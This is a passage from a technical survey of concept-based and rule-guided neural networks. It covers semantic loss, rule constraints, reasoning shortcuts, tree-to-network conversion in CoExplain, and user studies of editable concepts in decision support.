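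That advantage was largest where the vectors held more information than the probabilities, which suggests that the extra information affects which rule the model chooses. Two sparrows with identical concept probabilities can get different rules, and so different labels, because their vectors differ. The rule shows exactly how the label follows from the probabilities, but why the model chose that rule for that bird remains hidden in two networks and a set of unnamed numbers. The program summarises a whole class only approximately, by rounding the rules from all the training examples and joining them with "or". According to the paper, the result may not match the model's exact reasoning.

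Correcting a concept changes the vector from which the reasoner builds its rule, so a birdwatcher who sets "striped chest" to 0 may get a new rule instead of seeing the old one applied to the corrected value.

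## Expert rules and user feedback as loss terms

Tree regularisation accepts any rule as long as it is short, but an expert often has a particular rule in mind, such as "if the chest is striped and the eyebrow is not warm-coloured, the bird is an A". A network trained on a small or misleading set of photographs may never learn that rule, so the expert needs a way to include it in training.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

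A rule is either true or false of a bird, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability that the rule holds instead. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.9 for the striped chest, 0.2 for the warm eyebrow and 0.6 for species A. Of the eight possible combinations, only one breaks the rule: a striped chest, no warm eyebrow and a species other than A. If the three are independent, that combination has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288. The rule therefore holds with a probability of 0.712, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.712 = 0.34. The general formula is

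−ln Σ [Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ)].

The sum runs over all combinations that satisfy the rule. Within each combination, i runs over the properties that are present and j over those that are absent. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to the data loss.

Raising the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.9 would lower the semantic loss to 0.07, as would lowering the probability of stripes from 0.9 to 0.225. If no other term in the training loss keeps the concept values accurate, the network can learn to satisfy the rule by predicting the wrong concepts for the chest. To change only the label predictor, an engineer can hold the concept encoder fixed while applying the penalty.

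Many other rule losses use fuzzy logic, which replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic such as multiplication. The penalty can then depend on how a rule is worded. For example, "striped and striped" means the same as "striped", but if "striped" has a value of 0.9, multiplication gives "striped and striped" a value of 0.81. The semantic loss is the same for all logically equivalent wordings.

A rule loss also works on images without labels. Xu and colleagues used the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class. This raised accuracy from 78.5 to 98.4 per cent when only 100 handwritten digits were labelled, but made no difference when all of them were. Most of the gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident answers, because a loss term that rewards confidence without using any rule reached 96.3 per cent.

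An older method uses the rule to build a teacher from the network's own outputs. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules* (2016), Hu, Ma and colleagues multiply each label's probability by e^(−C × violation) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The violation is 0 if the label satisfies the rule and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose the network gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B for a bird that is clearly striped and has no warm eyebrow, so that B breaks the rule. With C = 2, B's 0.4 shrinks to 0.054, and after rescaling the teacher gives A 0.92. The network then trains on a mixture of the true labels and the teacher's probabilities, and the program rebuilds the teacher as the network changes. Under one of their rules, a sentence containing "but" should have the same sentiment as the part after that word.

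### Penalties and guarantees

A penalty makes violations rarer but does not prevent them all. Xu and colleagues trained a network to find the shortest path through a small grid, under the rule that its output must be a connected path between the two given points. The semantic loss raised the share of completely correct answers from 5.6 to 28.5 per cent and the share of valid paths from 7.0 to 69.9 per cent, so about three in ten outputs still broke the rule. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) that the rule is not used after training. Even a network that never breaks it on the training data may do so on new inputs.

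Konstantinov and Utkin (2024), in *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning*, make the outputs satisfy the rules by construction. Their basic procedure has three steps:

1. List every combination of concept values and labels, and delete those that break a rule.
2. Let the network's last layer produce one score per remaining combination, and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
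3. To get the probability of a concept or label, add up the probabilities of the combinations that contain it.

One example has two woodpecker species, two head colours and three bill shapes, which make 12 combinations. The rule is that a bird with a red head and a dagger-shaped or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This excludes two combinations, so the network scores the remaining ten.

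A variant starts from probabilities for all combinations, deletes the forbidden ones and rescales the rest. For the sparrow, it deletes the combination with a probability of 0.288 and divides the others by 0.712. The probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.84, but the concept probabilities also change, from 0.90 to 0.86 for the striped chest and from 0.20 to 0.28 for the warm eyebrow.

The guarantee covers the distribution over combinations, so rounding each probability separately can still break the rule. Suppose the network gives probability 0.4 to a plain-chested B without a warm eyebrow, 0.3 to a striped B with one, and 0.3 to a striped A without one. All three obey the rule. The separate probabilities are 0.6 for stripes, 0.3 for the warm eyebrow and 0.3 for A, which round to a striped B without a warm eyebrow, and the rule forbids that combination. Choosing the most probable combination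 avoids this.

Each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. Ten concepts and two species give 2,048 combinations, while the 112 concepts and 200 species of the bird dataset give about 10³⁶. The semantic loss has the same difficulty in principle, but a single rule about three properties needs only eight terms, however many other concepts there are. Xu and colleagues convert larger sets of rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the same sum. This takes time proportional to the circuit's size, which can still be enormous for some rules.

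Konstantinov and Utkin likewise list combinations only for concepts that the rules mention. They also propose replacing the list with inequalities, one for each simple rule. For the sparrow, the inequality is

P(no striped chest) + P(warm eyebrow) + P(A) ≥ 1.

This takes much less computation when there are few rules. However, the inequalities for several rules together are not always equivalent to the rules, although the paper states that they are. For example, suppose three rules forbid a crown from being both red and black, both red and white, or both black and white. A probability of 0.5 for each colour satisfies all three inequalities, but the probabilities then add up to 1.5. Their sum cannot exceed 1 because the rules allow at most one colour. The guarantee can therefore fail when rules interact.

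In the main experiment, the label depended on a digit's colour and on whether it was odd or even. The network with the built-in rule did better than networks without it when few of the 5,000 images had labels, but not when half of them did.

### Telling a network what to ignore

A user may not know the right rule but may recognise a wrong reason. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, let a user forbid a concept and then retrain the network with a penalty on its explanation. For each forbidden concept, the penalty is

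λ × (slope of Σ ln p_k with respect to the concept's value)²,

where p_k is the probability of class k. The program adds this up over the training images. Suppose a bird feeder has a weight of 2 in the score for species A, and the network gives A a probability of 0.8. With two species, the slope is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.8) = −1.2, and its square is 1.44. With a weight of 0.5 and the same probability, the square would be only 0.09, so training reduces the feeder's weight. The formula has a gap, however. At a probability of exactly 0.5 the slope is zero, however large the weight.

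Stammer and colleagues tested the idea on CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes with planted false cues. Class 1 scenes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but its colour is random in the test images. Class 2 has a similar false cue involving material, and class 3 has none. The concept model first lists each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second network classifies the scene from that list. They compared this approach with an ordinary image network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

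| Model | Simulated feedback | Validation, false cues present | Test, false cues broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | None | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Image network | Relevant objects marked in the image | 99.7 | 70.8 |
| Concept model | None | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Concept model | Correct rule for every class | 100.0 | 91.3 |

Marking the relevant objects hardly helped the image network, because the cube's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. But on a version with seven classes, marking them raised the network's accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent. The correct rules improved the concept model by about as much, from 91.0 to 95.0 per cent.

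The gain to 91.3 per cent required a user who knew the correct rule for every class. Stammer and colleagues also tried a single instruction, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3. Since the classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent. Results varied a lot between runs, but on average these losses offset most of the gain on class 1, even though the instruction was correct. No real users took part, and the researchers assumed nearly perfect concept values.

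### Building permitted links into the network

An expert may know which concepts are relevant to a label without knowing the exact rule. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have the expert draw a graph of permitted links among concepts and from concepts to labels. The program converts the graph into a table of 0s and 1s and multiplies the network's weights by them. A 0 between the concept "feeder" and the label "species A" keeps that weight at zero throughout training, so the feeder's value can't affect A's score. A 1 only permits an influence, and training determines its size and direction.

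The graph doesn't fully control what information each concept uses. Each concept has its own group of inner values, and the graph determines which groups may affect which concepts. But all the groups come from the same image network, so the group for "striped chest" can still contain information about the feeder.

Restricted links from concepts to labels reduced leakage in one test. Kalampalikis and colleagues used small pictures of clothing with eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts cannot distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover, and a linear classifier using their true values was right 60 per cent of the time. A soft model with restricted links among concepts, but none from concepts to labels, reached 90 per cent, so it must have used extra information in the concept values. With restricted links to the labels, accuracy was 57 per cent. Their measure counts leakage only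 when a model is more accurate than the classifier using the true concepts, so it could miss smaller amounts.

To recover the lost accuracy, they added unnamed values that bypass the concepts. They switched these values off at random during training to make the model rely on the concepts where possible. Accuracy on the clothing data rose to 92.4 per cent, close to an ordinary network's 92.7 per cent.

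For the bird photographs, the expert graph linked each concept to the others of its type, such as colour or pattern. The model using this graph predicted 86.9 per cent of concept values correctly, compared with 90.3 and 95.2 per cent for two models that learn the relationships between concepts from data. Kalampalikis and colleagues take this as a warning that links which do not match the true dependencies can reduce a model's performance.

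### Correct labels from wrong concepts

The main objection to rule-based training is that a network can satisfy every rule while attaching the wrong meanings to the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut. It arises when a network is trained with task labels and rules but few or no concept labels.

Suppose a car must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training data record only whether it should stop. A network that confuses the two concepts makes no mistakes:

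| Scene | Network's "pedestrian" | Network's "red light" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | No | No | Go |
| Pedestrian only | No | Yes | Stop |
| Red light only | Yes | No | Stop |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Stop |

The error becomes dangerous when an engineer reuses the concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance then drives on when there is a pedestrian on the road ahead. Correcting individual concept values or editing the rule is equally risky if the network's "red light" concept represents something else.

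Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of such solutions. In effect, it counts the ways to assign concept values to the true situations without changing any label. Here the clear road must get "no, no", while each of the other three scenes can get any of the three combinations that mean "stop". That makes 3³ = 27 assignments, only one of which is correct. More photographs of the same four scenes would not reduce this number.

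*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. An engineer can find some of them before training by swapping two concepts in a rule. "Pedestrian or red light" means the same after the swap, so the labels don't distinguish the two concepts. A rule can pass this test and still allow shortcuts. The rule that a bird is an A exactly when it has a striped chest and no warm eyebrow changes meaning after the swap, but it still allows 27 assignments of the concepts, including one that describes every plain-chested B without a warm eyebrow as having both features.

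Several remedies reduce the number of shortcuts:

- **Concept labels.** Labels for every concept in every kind of scene leave only the correct assignment, but they are the expense that rules were supposed to save.
- **A second task.** If the car must also sound its horn exactly when there is a pedestrian, only 4 of the 27 assignments survive.
- **Separate detectors.** If the pedestrian value can depend only on pedestrians and the red-light value only on lights, just the correct assignment remains. This does not work for every rule. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two features is present, both detectors can be reversed without changing any label.

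In the 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three methods, including the semantic loss, on adding two handwritten digits. Between 83 and 100 per cent of the accurate models learned a shortcut, even though the training data covered every pair of digits. None learned one when the networks had to recognise each digit separately. But separate recognition failed when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 pairs, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.99 for the sums but close to 0 for the digits. Adding some concept labels and a penalty that favours using all digits equally raised the digit scores to 0.88 and 0.99 for two of the methods, but only to 0.42 for the semantic loss. In another test, all three methods scored at least 0.98 when trained on sums and products together.

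The problem also occurs with real photographs, even in models that cannot break the rules, such as traffic rules. On driving scenes with 21 concepts, one such model had an F1 score of 0.71 for actions and 0.39 for concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to about 0.6 and lowered the action score to 0.68.

### When the expert's rule is wrong

Marconato and colleagues' analysis assumes that the rules are correct. If they are not, a penalty and a guarantee fail in different ways. Suppose that only 70 per cent of birds with a striped chest and no warm eyebrow are As, although the expert's rule makes all of them As. If the label predictor receives hard concepts, these birds all look the same to it. With a weight of λ on the semantic loss, the best probability for A is

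(0.7 + λ) / (1 + λ).

The predicted probability is correct at λ = 0, where it is 0.7, but rises to 0.85 at λ = 1 and 0.97 at λ = 9. The penalty makes the model overconfident, but if the rule loss stays high, an engineer can see that the rule conflicts with the data and lower λ.

Konstantinov and Utkin's network guarantees that its predictions follow the rules, so it cannot compromise in this way. If a photograph shows a bird of species B with a striped chest and without a warm eyebrow, the network must give this true combination a probability of zero. If the training loss weights errors in the two concepts and the species equally, the best the network can do is give each of the three correct values a probability of two thirds. The wrong rule about species therefore also lowers the network's confidence about the clearly visible chest and eyebrow.

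Feedback about what to ignore can be too broad. In CLEVR-Hans3, forbidding the use of grey is correct, but forbidding the use of any colour would be wrong, because class 3 is defined by a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. Where concept labels exist, an engineer can count how many training examples break a proposed rule before using it. This count is less useful when the training examples share a false cue, because a correct instruction to ignore the cue then appears to conflict with the evidence.

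## Editing a decision tree to retrain a network

A rule loss needs an engineer to turn the expert's rule into a formula and choose its weight. CoExplain, the system in Chen and colleagues' *Editable XAI*, automates this work. The user draws a decision tree on the screen, and a program converts it into a neural network. Training then fits the network to data while penalising departures from the user's tree. There are three steps:

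1. The program fits a decision tree to the outputs of a trained network and displays it as a flowchart.
2. The user changes the tree or draws a new one, and the program converts the result into a network that makes the same decisions.
3. The program retrains the new network on data and extracts another tree from it. The user can accept this tree, copy parts of it or ignore it.

The second step replaces the original network with one that contains only what the user's tree contains, so retraining has to recover anything else the original had learned. In Chen and colleagues' experiments the loss was probably small, because the extracted trees agreed with their networks on about 97 per cent of cases. It would matter more for the sepsis networks, because some of their trees disagreed with them on almost one patient in five.

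The design came from a preliminary study in which 14 people from a university built rules in a simple editor while thinking aloud. Each received a guideline rule for every task. Most preferred to write rules that matched their own reasoning, even though the guideline rules were more accurate. They had trouble choosing thresholds, for example because they did not know a normal resting blood pressure, and the accuracy of their rules often stopped improving after several rounds of edits. They wanted suggestions for thresholds and extra branches that would keep the core of their own rules.

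### Converting a tree into a network

CoExplain builds on *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* (2017), which uses a tree's paths only as a guide to the network's layers and starting weights, so the network need not reproduce the tree. *Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also carries over the rules themselves from trees that people have written, as does CoExplain.

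Take the two-test sparrow tree, in which a bird is an A if its chest is striped and its eyebrow is warm-coloured, and otherwise a B. Suppose the inputs are soft concept values, s for the striped chest and e for the warm eyebrow, and each test asks whether the value is above 0.5. The first layer of the network has two neurons per test, one for each result:

- striped = step(s − 0.5)
- plain = step(0.5 − s)
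- warm = step(e − 0.5)
- not warm = step(0.5 − e)

The step function returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one. The second layer has one neuron for each path through the tree. To combine the conditions on a path, the network needs an arithmetic version of "and". For two values p and q, CoExplain uses max(0, p + q − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1:

- path 1 = plain
- path 2 = max(0, striped + warm − 1)
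- path 3 = max(0, striped + not warm − 1)

The output layer has one neuron per species. For paths that lead to the same species, "or" is their sum with an upper limit of 1:

- A = min(1, path 2)
- B = min(1, path 1 + path 3)

For a bird with s = 0.9 and e = 0.8, "striped" and "warm" are both 1, so path 2 is 1 and the other paths are 0. The network returns A, as the tree does, and they agree on every other bird.

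The conversion that Chen and colleagues call exact is exact only with step functions, which give gradient descent no slope to follow. For training, they therefore substitute the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold, so the neurons return values between 0 and 1. If "striped" is 0.9 and "warm" is 0.7, path 2 is 0.6. The opposite neurons return 0.1 and 0.3, so B gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the label is still A.

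With a gradual sigmoid, the network can return a different label from the tree. The paper's formulas multiply each attribute by 1 or −1, which is too little for quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose s and e are both 0.9, well above the threshold. The sigmoid of 0.4 is 0.60, so A gets 0.60 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.20. B gets 0.40 from the "plain" neuron, so the network returns B where the tree returns A. Multiplying the first layer's weights and constants by 10 would sharpen the sigmoid, raising A to 0.96 and lowering B to 0.02. *Neural Random Forests* (2016), an earlier method for converting trees, has adjustable settings for this sharpness. The problem doesn't arise for an age in years, because five years above the threshold already gives 0.99, but it could for the two yes-or-no attributes in one of the user study's tasks. An engineer should therefore check that the smooth network still reproduces the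 tree before training it further.

The "and" formula also limits training, because its slope is zero on up to half of the possible inputs, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out. If "striped" is 0.3 and "warm" is 0.6 for a bird, path 2 is 0 and stays at 0 after any small change to either threshold, so that bird provides no information for training path 2. Where the slope is not zero, it is 1, so the signal does not fade on its way back to the thresholds.

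### Retraining towards the data and the user's tree

CoExplain offers two kinds of improvement. The more conservative kind trains only the constants in the first layer, which hold the thresholds. It may change a test for an age above 38 to one for an age above 40, but it keeps the tests in the same order. The user can also lock a threshold so that training does not change its constants.

The more drastic kind trains all the weights and can add, remove or rearrange tests. To make room for new tests, the program adds spare neurons with all their weights set to zero. If these weights are exactly zero, the spare neurons in the "and" layer can never learn anything, because each one outputs 0 and has outgoing weights of 0, so the gradient of the loss is zero for every weight into or out of it. Small random starting weights would solve this.

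The training loss has three terms:

data loss + λ_b × behaviour loss + λ_t × distance loss.

The data loss is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs and the true labels. The behaviour loss measures the network's disagreement with the labels from the user's tree, and the distance loss concerns the shape of the tree. Two on-screen sliders set λ_b, for similar predictions, and λ_t, for similar structure.

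Chen and colleagues describe the behaviour loss in two ways. In the main text, it compares the labels of the newly extracted tree with those of the user's tree. Like path length, this comparison has no useful gradient. In a diagram caption, the loss compares the network's own outputs with the user's labels, which does give a useful gradient. This second version has the same effect as a semantic loss for the user's rules, so it makes the network overconfident where a rule has exceptions.

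The distance loss uses the tree edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and changes that turn one tree into the other. This is a poor measure of how differently two trees decide. A sparrow tree that tests the eyebrow first and the chest second gives the same labels as the original, but its distance is 2 because both tests have changed places. Changing the label for plain-chested birds from B to A is a single edit, but if six of ten sparrows have plain chests, it affects all six. The distance is closer to a measure of how familiar the new tree will look to the user, so CoExplain also needs the behaviour loss.

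The result can also depend on the software. Henderson's *Zhang-Shasha* documents a Python library for the algorithm that CoExplain uses. By default, the library compares the text of two nodes character by character if the necessary add-on is installed. Changing a threshold from 140 to 150 then counts as one edit, while changing it from 99 to 100 counts as three.

### Whether the distance loss reduces the distance

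Tree edit distance has no useful slope either, so CoExplain trains a second network to estimate it from the main network's weights θ, much as tree regularisation does for path length. Let d be the true distance and d̂ the estimate. The paper gives the distance loss as the mean squared error between them, which for a single tree is

(d̂ − d)².

As printed, this term trains the estimator but does not penalise distance, because it is small whenever the estimate is accurate, however far the new tree is from the user's. If the true distance and the estimate are both 5, the loss is 0 and does not move the new tree closer to the user's. If the estimate is 3 instead, the loss is 4 and its slope with respect to the estimate is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4, so a downhill step raises the estimate. If that step changes θ, it moves the main network towards weights with a larger estimated distance.

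Wu and colleagues keep the two jobs apart. They fit their surrogate by squared error and then use its output as the penalty. The same division for CoExplain would be:

- Fit the estimator by minimising (d̂ − d)² over the estimator's own weights.
- Train the main network by minimising data loss + λ_b × behaviour loss + λ_t × d̂(θ) over θ.

The software may well do this, since the stated purpose of the term is to keep the new tree similar to the user's. The published results don't show whether it does, because no experiment varies λ_t alone. The trees could also have stayed close to the users' versions because the network starts from the user's tree, the behaviour loss discourages different decisions, and the user chooses which suggestions to keep.

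### The user study

Chen and colleagues recruited 43 people through a university mailing list. Fifteen could only read the model's tree, 14 wrote and edited rules by hand and could see the rules' accuracy, and the remaining 14 used CoExplain. In three tasks, everyone predicted whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low. Each task had four or five attributes, such as age, education and weekly working hours.

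To create a disagreement between people and model, the researchers split each dataset in two, dividing the income and heart disease data by sex and the house data by the building's age. They trained the original network on one part (the original data) and derived a short guideline tree for each task from the other (the guideline data). They taught these trees to all participants, whose knowledge therefore came from different people or houses than the network's training data.

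The table gives averages over the three tasks. The distance is the number of edits between the final model's tree and the guideline tree.

| Measure | Read-only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original data, per cent | 78.9 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| Accuracy on guideline data, per cent | 49.5 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| Distance from guideline tree | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edits made by the user | – | 14.05 | 9.00 |
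| Rounds of editing | – | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time, minutes | – | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Editing by hand lowered accuracy on the original data by 19 points, and CoExplain's suggestions recovered about half of that loss. On the guideline data, averages were much higher with both kinds of editing than with reading alone, but the main effect of condition was not statistically significant. The effect also differed strongly between tasks, so the averages do not establish a general advantage. The paper's conclusion calls CoExplain's performance near-optimal, which is generous for a model that scored 9 points below the unedited one on the original data.

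The edited heart-disease model is the better choice for a hospital whose patients resemble the guideline data, but if the patients resemble the original data, users have made a good model worse by adding rules that hold for the other sex.

In one session on the income task, the participant's first tree was 66.0 per cent accurate on the training data, and the program suggested four edits that raised this to 71.8 per cent. The participant accepted them and made further changes by hand, which lowered accuracy to 68.6 per cent. The program's next version reached 71.9 per cent. A second round of manual changes lowered accuracy slightly, to 71.8 per cent, and the program's last version, which the participant kept, reached 73.8 per cent.

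The comparison of editing times may exaggerate CoExplain's advantage. The 14 people who edited by hand appear to be the same 14 who took part in the preliminary study, because Chen and colleagues analysed that study's predictions together with the later ones. Participants in the preliminary study had to think aloud while they edited, which takes time. If so, they also finished before CoExplain existed, so assignment to the three groups cannot have been entirely random, although the paper describes it as random.

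### Did editing improve understanding?

For each task, participants saw 20 cases and guessed what the model would predict, first without its tree and then with it. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses each time.

| Task | Read-only | Editing by hand | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6, then 77.1 | 80.6, then 87.5 | 81.4, then 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6, then 61.9 | 82.5, then 89.6 | 80.6, then 87.6 |
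| Heart disease | 60.5, then 74.4 | 89.2, then 92.8 | 84.4, then 93.9 |

Both groups of editors did significantly better than the readers and did not differ significantly from each other. They also rated their understanding of the model's decisions higher, at 1.7 and 1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.3 for the readers. One participant said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' advantage to the generation effect, the tendency to remember material better after producing it oneself.

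However, the groups were predicting different models. Readers predicted a network whose rules conflicted with what they had just learned, while editors predicted one that followed rules they had written themselves, often starting from the guideline tree. The editors' networks might be easier to predict even for someone who had never edited anything. A fairer test would show another group trees that other participants had edited. If this group predicted the resulting networks as well as the editors did, editing itself would not explain the difference.

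The readers' results for house prices are also odd. The trees matched their networks on about 97 per cent of house-price cases, so anyone who followed the flowchart should have been right nearly every time, but readers with the flowchart in front of them were right only 62 per cent of the time. This suggests that people will not always follow a tree by hand, even though the usual argument for trees is that they can. Participants may have overruled branches that seemed implausible; one complained that more bedrooms led to a low price when they should have led to a high one. Alternatively, they may have found the tree hard to work through. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), which shares an author, Lim, with CoExplain, reports that people find decision-tree rules harder to recall and apply than linear weights.

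*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives some independent support, from a different task, for editing a tree over only reading it. Fifty people played a cooking game with a computer-controlled partner. Ten of them could edit the partner's decision tree between rounds, ten could only look at it, and ten played with the same partner without seeing its tree. The best scores were significantly higher with editing than with viewing in the more complex of two kitchens, but not in the simpler one. Viewing the tree gave no measurable benefit over not seeing it. Nobody had taught these players a correct tree, so prior instruction is a less likely explanation here.

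Another ten players had a neural network as their partner. It did significantly better than all the tree partners in the simpler kitchen, but its lead over the edited trees in the complex kitchen was not significant. The network was stronger in the complex kitchen before any editing, scoring 295 points in simulations while the unedited tree scored 171. Players familiar with decision trees improved more in that kitchen, which suggests that editing will not help everyone equally.

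### What the CoExplain study leaves untested

The study's main measures of alignment favour the editors by design. Everyone learned the guideline tree, but only the editors could put it into the model, and copying it exactly would have given a distance of 0. The results therefore show that people can transfer rules they have just learned into a network, which is simpler than working out from their own experience what is wrong with a model.

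The editors also started from the guideline tree, not the original network's tree, and wrote their own rules, which the network then had to follow. Chen and colleagues call this a "human-first" setting. It tests the second and third steps of CoExplain, but not the full cycle in which a user reads what a trained network does, finds a mistake and corrects it.

It is also unclear what the neural network contributes. The trees had at most 16 leaves and the networks about 150 neurons, and the two agreed almost everywhere. An ordinary search program could keep the user's tests and look for better thresholds directly in the tree, without conversion, a smooth approximation or a second network to estimate distances. The study does not compare its method with such a search. The case for a network is stronger for larger problems, but larger trees are harder for people to review. A tree with ten levels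 can correspond to a network of 20,460 neurons, which a computer can train easily, but no user could review the tree on a screen. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing such a model into smaller parts that people can edit separately.

The CoExplain paper also compares editing with another way of changing a network, labelling more examples. On the heart-disease task, the original network was trained further on labels generated by the guideline tree. Matching the average result of CoExplain's users took 148 labelled patients. At 6.6 seconds per label, a person would need about 16 minutes to label that many, compared with 3.4 minutes of editing. The comparison assumes that the user already has a good rule to write down. A doctor who can recognise high-risk patients but cannot state the thresholds might find labelling easier.

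All the attributes in the three tasks came from tables, so the network never had to recognise them. In a concept bottleneck model, CoExplain could replace the label predictor, and the birdwatcher could edit its tree of concepts. But editing the tree would not correct the concept encoder's mistakes, and retraining could introduce thresholds that exploit leakage.

The paper comes closest to using concepts in a demonstration on heart recordings. Software measured features such as the duration of each phase of the heartbeat, and nine decision trees from a medical textbook supplied the rules for 21 diagnoses. After training, the networks were 92.0 per cent accurate, with an AUC of 0.84. The accuracy means little by itself, because answering "absent" every time would be right 90 to 95 per cent of the time if a typical patient has one or two of the 21 diagnoses. Fixed signal-processing rules produced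 the features, rather than a learned encoder, and the textbook trees took the place of a user's edits.

### When users write mistakes into the tree

Chen and colleagues regard the retraining step as a partial safeguard against wrong rules, because the data can correct a poor threshold or expose a useless branch. This works only if the data are more reliable than the user. When the user wants to remove a false cue, such as the bird feeder in the photographs of species A, retraining on the data tends to restore it. Locking thresholds does not prevent this, since the cue can return through a new test.

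People may also stop checking the suggestions. CoExplain's users accepted 90 per cent of the edits the program suggested. Some objected when it removed attributes they considered important, but one did not insist on keeping their own tree because the program would "just give me a better one". A high acceptance rate can mean that the suggestions were good or that people deferred to them, and the study does not separate the two.

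An expert's edit can still fit one case and harm others. In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo studied 21 health professionals and students who edited rules for a system that rates the arm movements of stroke patients. The participants chose rules and adjusted their thresholds, and the program combined these rules with a neural network whose weights stayed fixed. They also corrected labels, which the researchers used to train the network further. Before committing an edit, participants saw a forecast of its effect on performance and, in one condition, a map of how similar patients would regroup.

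| Update | Forecast only | Forecast and map |
|---|---|---|
| For one patient | +11.50 | +36.38 |
| Across patients | +2.38 | −5.05 |

The figures are changes in performance relative to the unedited system. With the map, people's edits improved performance far more for the patient in question, but applying their feedback across patients made the system worse. The decline was 2.95 among rehabilitation therapists with experience of stroke and 6.46 among the less experienced participants. A forecast for the case on the screen is therefore a poor basis for a global edit. The user also needs to see how the edit changes predictions for other cases.

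## What user studies find

Correcting a model's concepts is useful only if it leads to better decisions. A doctor may fix a concept value and then ignore the new label, or accept a wrong label because the concepts beside it look convincing. The main measure in user studies is therefore team accuracy, the share of cases that a person gets right with the model's help. Studies need to compare it with the accuracy of the person alone, the model alone, and people who see only the model's label. Without the label-only group, a study can't show whether the concepts added anything to the help people got from the label.

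When the model is wrong, the accuracy of the human-model team shows how often people follow its advice. Many studies separately ask people how much they trust the model. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on fact-checking with AI, distinguishes trust, the willingness to rely on a system, from overreliance, a behaviour that can result from too much trust, a slip or a wish to avoid responsibility. Other studies ask people to predict the model's output, which tests whether they understand the model even when it is wrong.

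### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people in two experiments. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people looked at photographs of Le Conte's and Savannah sparrows and chose the species. Everyone judged ten items without learning whether their answers were right. There were four groups:

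- **No support:** people saw only the email or photograph.
- **Label only:** they also saw the model's label.
- **Fixed concepts:** they saw the label and six concepts, in blue boxes if the model had detected them and grey boxes if not.
- **Editable concepts:** they could also click a box to reverse that concept and see whether the label changed.

The email concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird concepts included "striped chest" and "warm-coloured eyebrow". The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who always followed it would score 80 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

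| Items | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| All birds | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |
| Birds the model got right | 74 | 85 | 90 | 89 |

With the emails, all three kinds of help were significantly better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. With the birds, only the two concept groups did significantly better than people without help. The direct comparisons between the concept groups and the label-only group were not significant, so this result does not show that concepts help more than a label. Being able to edit the concepts rather than just see them made a difference of at most 1 point, and no group beat the model alone by more than 3 points.

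Concepts should be most useful when the model is wrong, because a visible mistake in the concepts can warn the user. The email experiment gives some support for this. On emails that the model misclassified, people with fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label. But the difference was only just significant, and people with editable concepts, who had the same information as those with fixed concepts, did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

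The bird experiment does not confirm the effect. The averages in the table imply that, of the birds the model misclassified, people classified about 69 per cent correctly without help, 55 per cent with the label, 50 per cent with fixed concepts and 60 per cent with editable ones. Rounding makes each figure uncertain by up to 5 points, but there is no sign that fixed concepts protected people from wrong advice. If fixed concepts helped more than the label did, it was because they led people to accept correct advice more often.

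### Who edited, and what they changed

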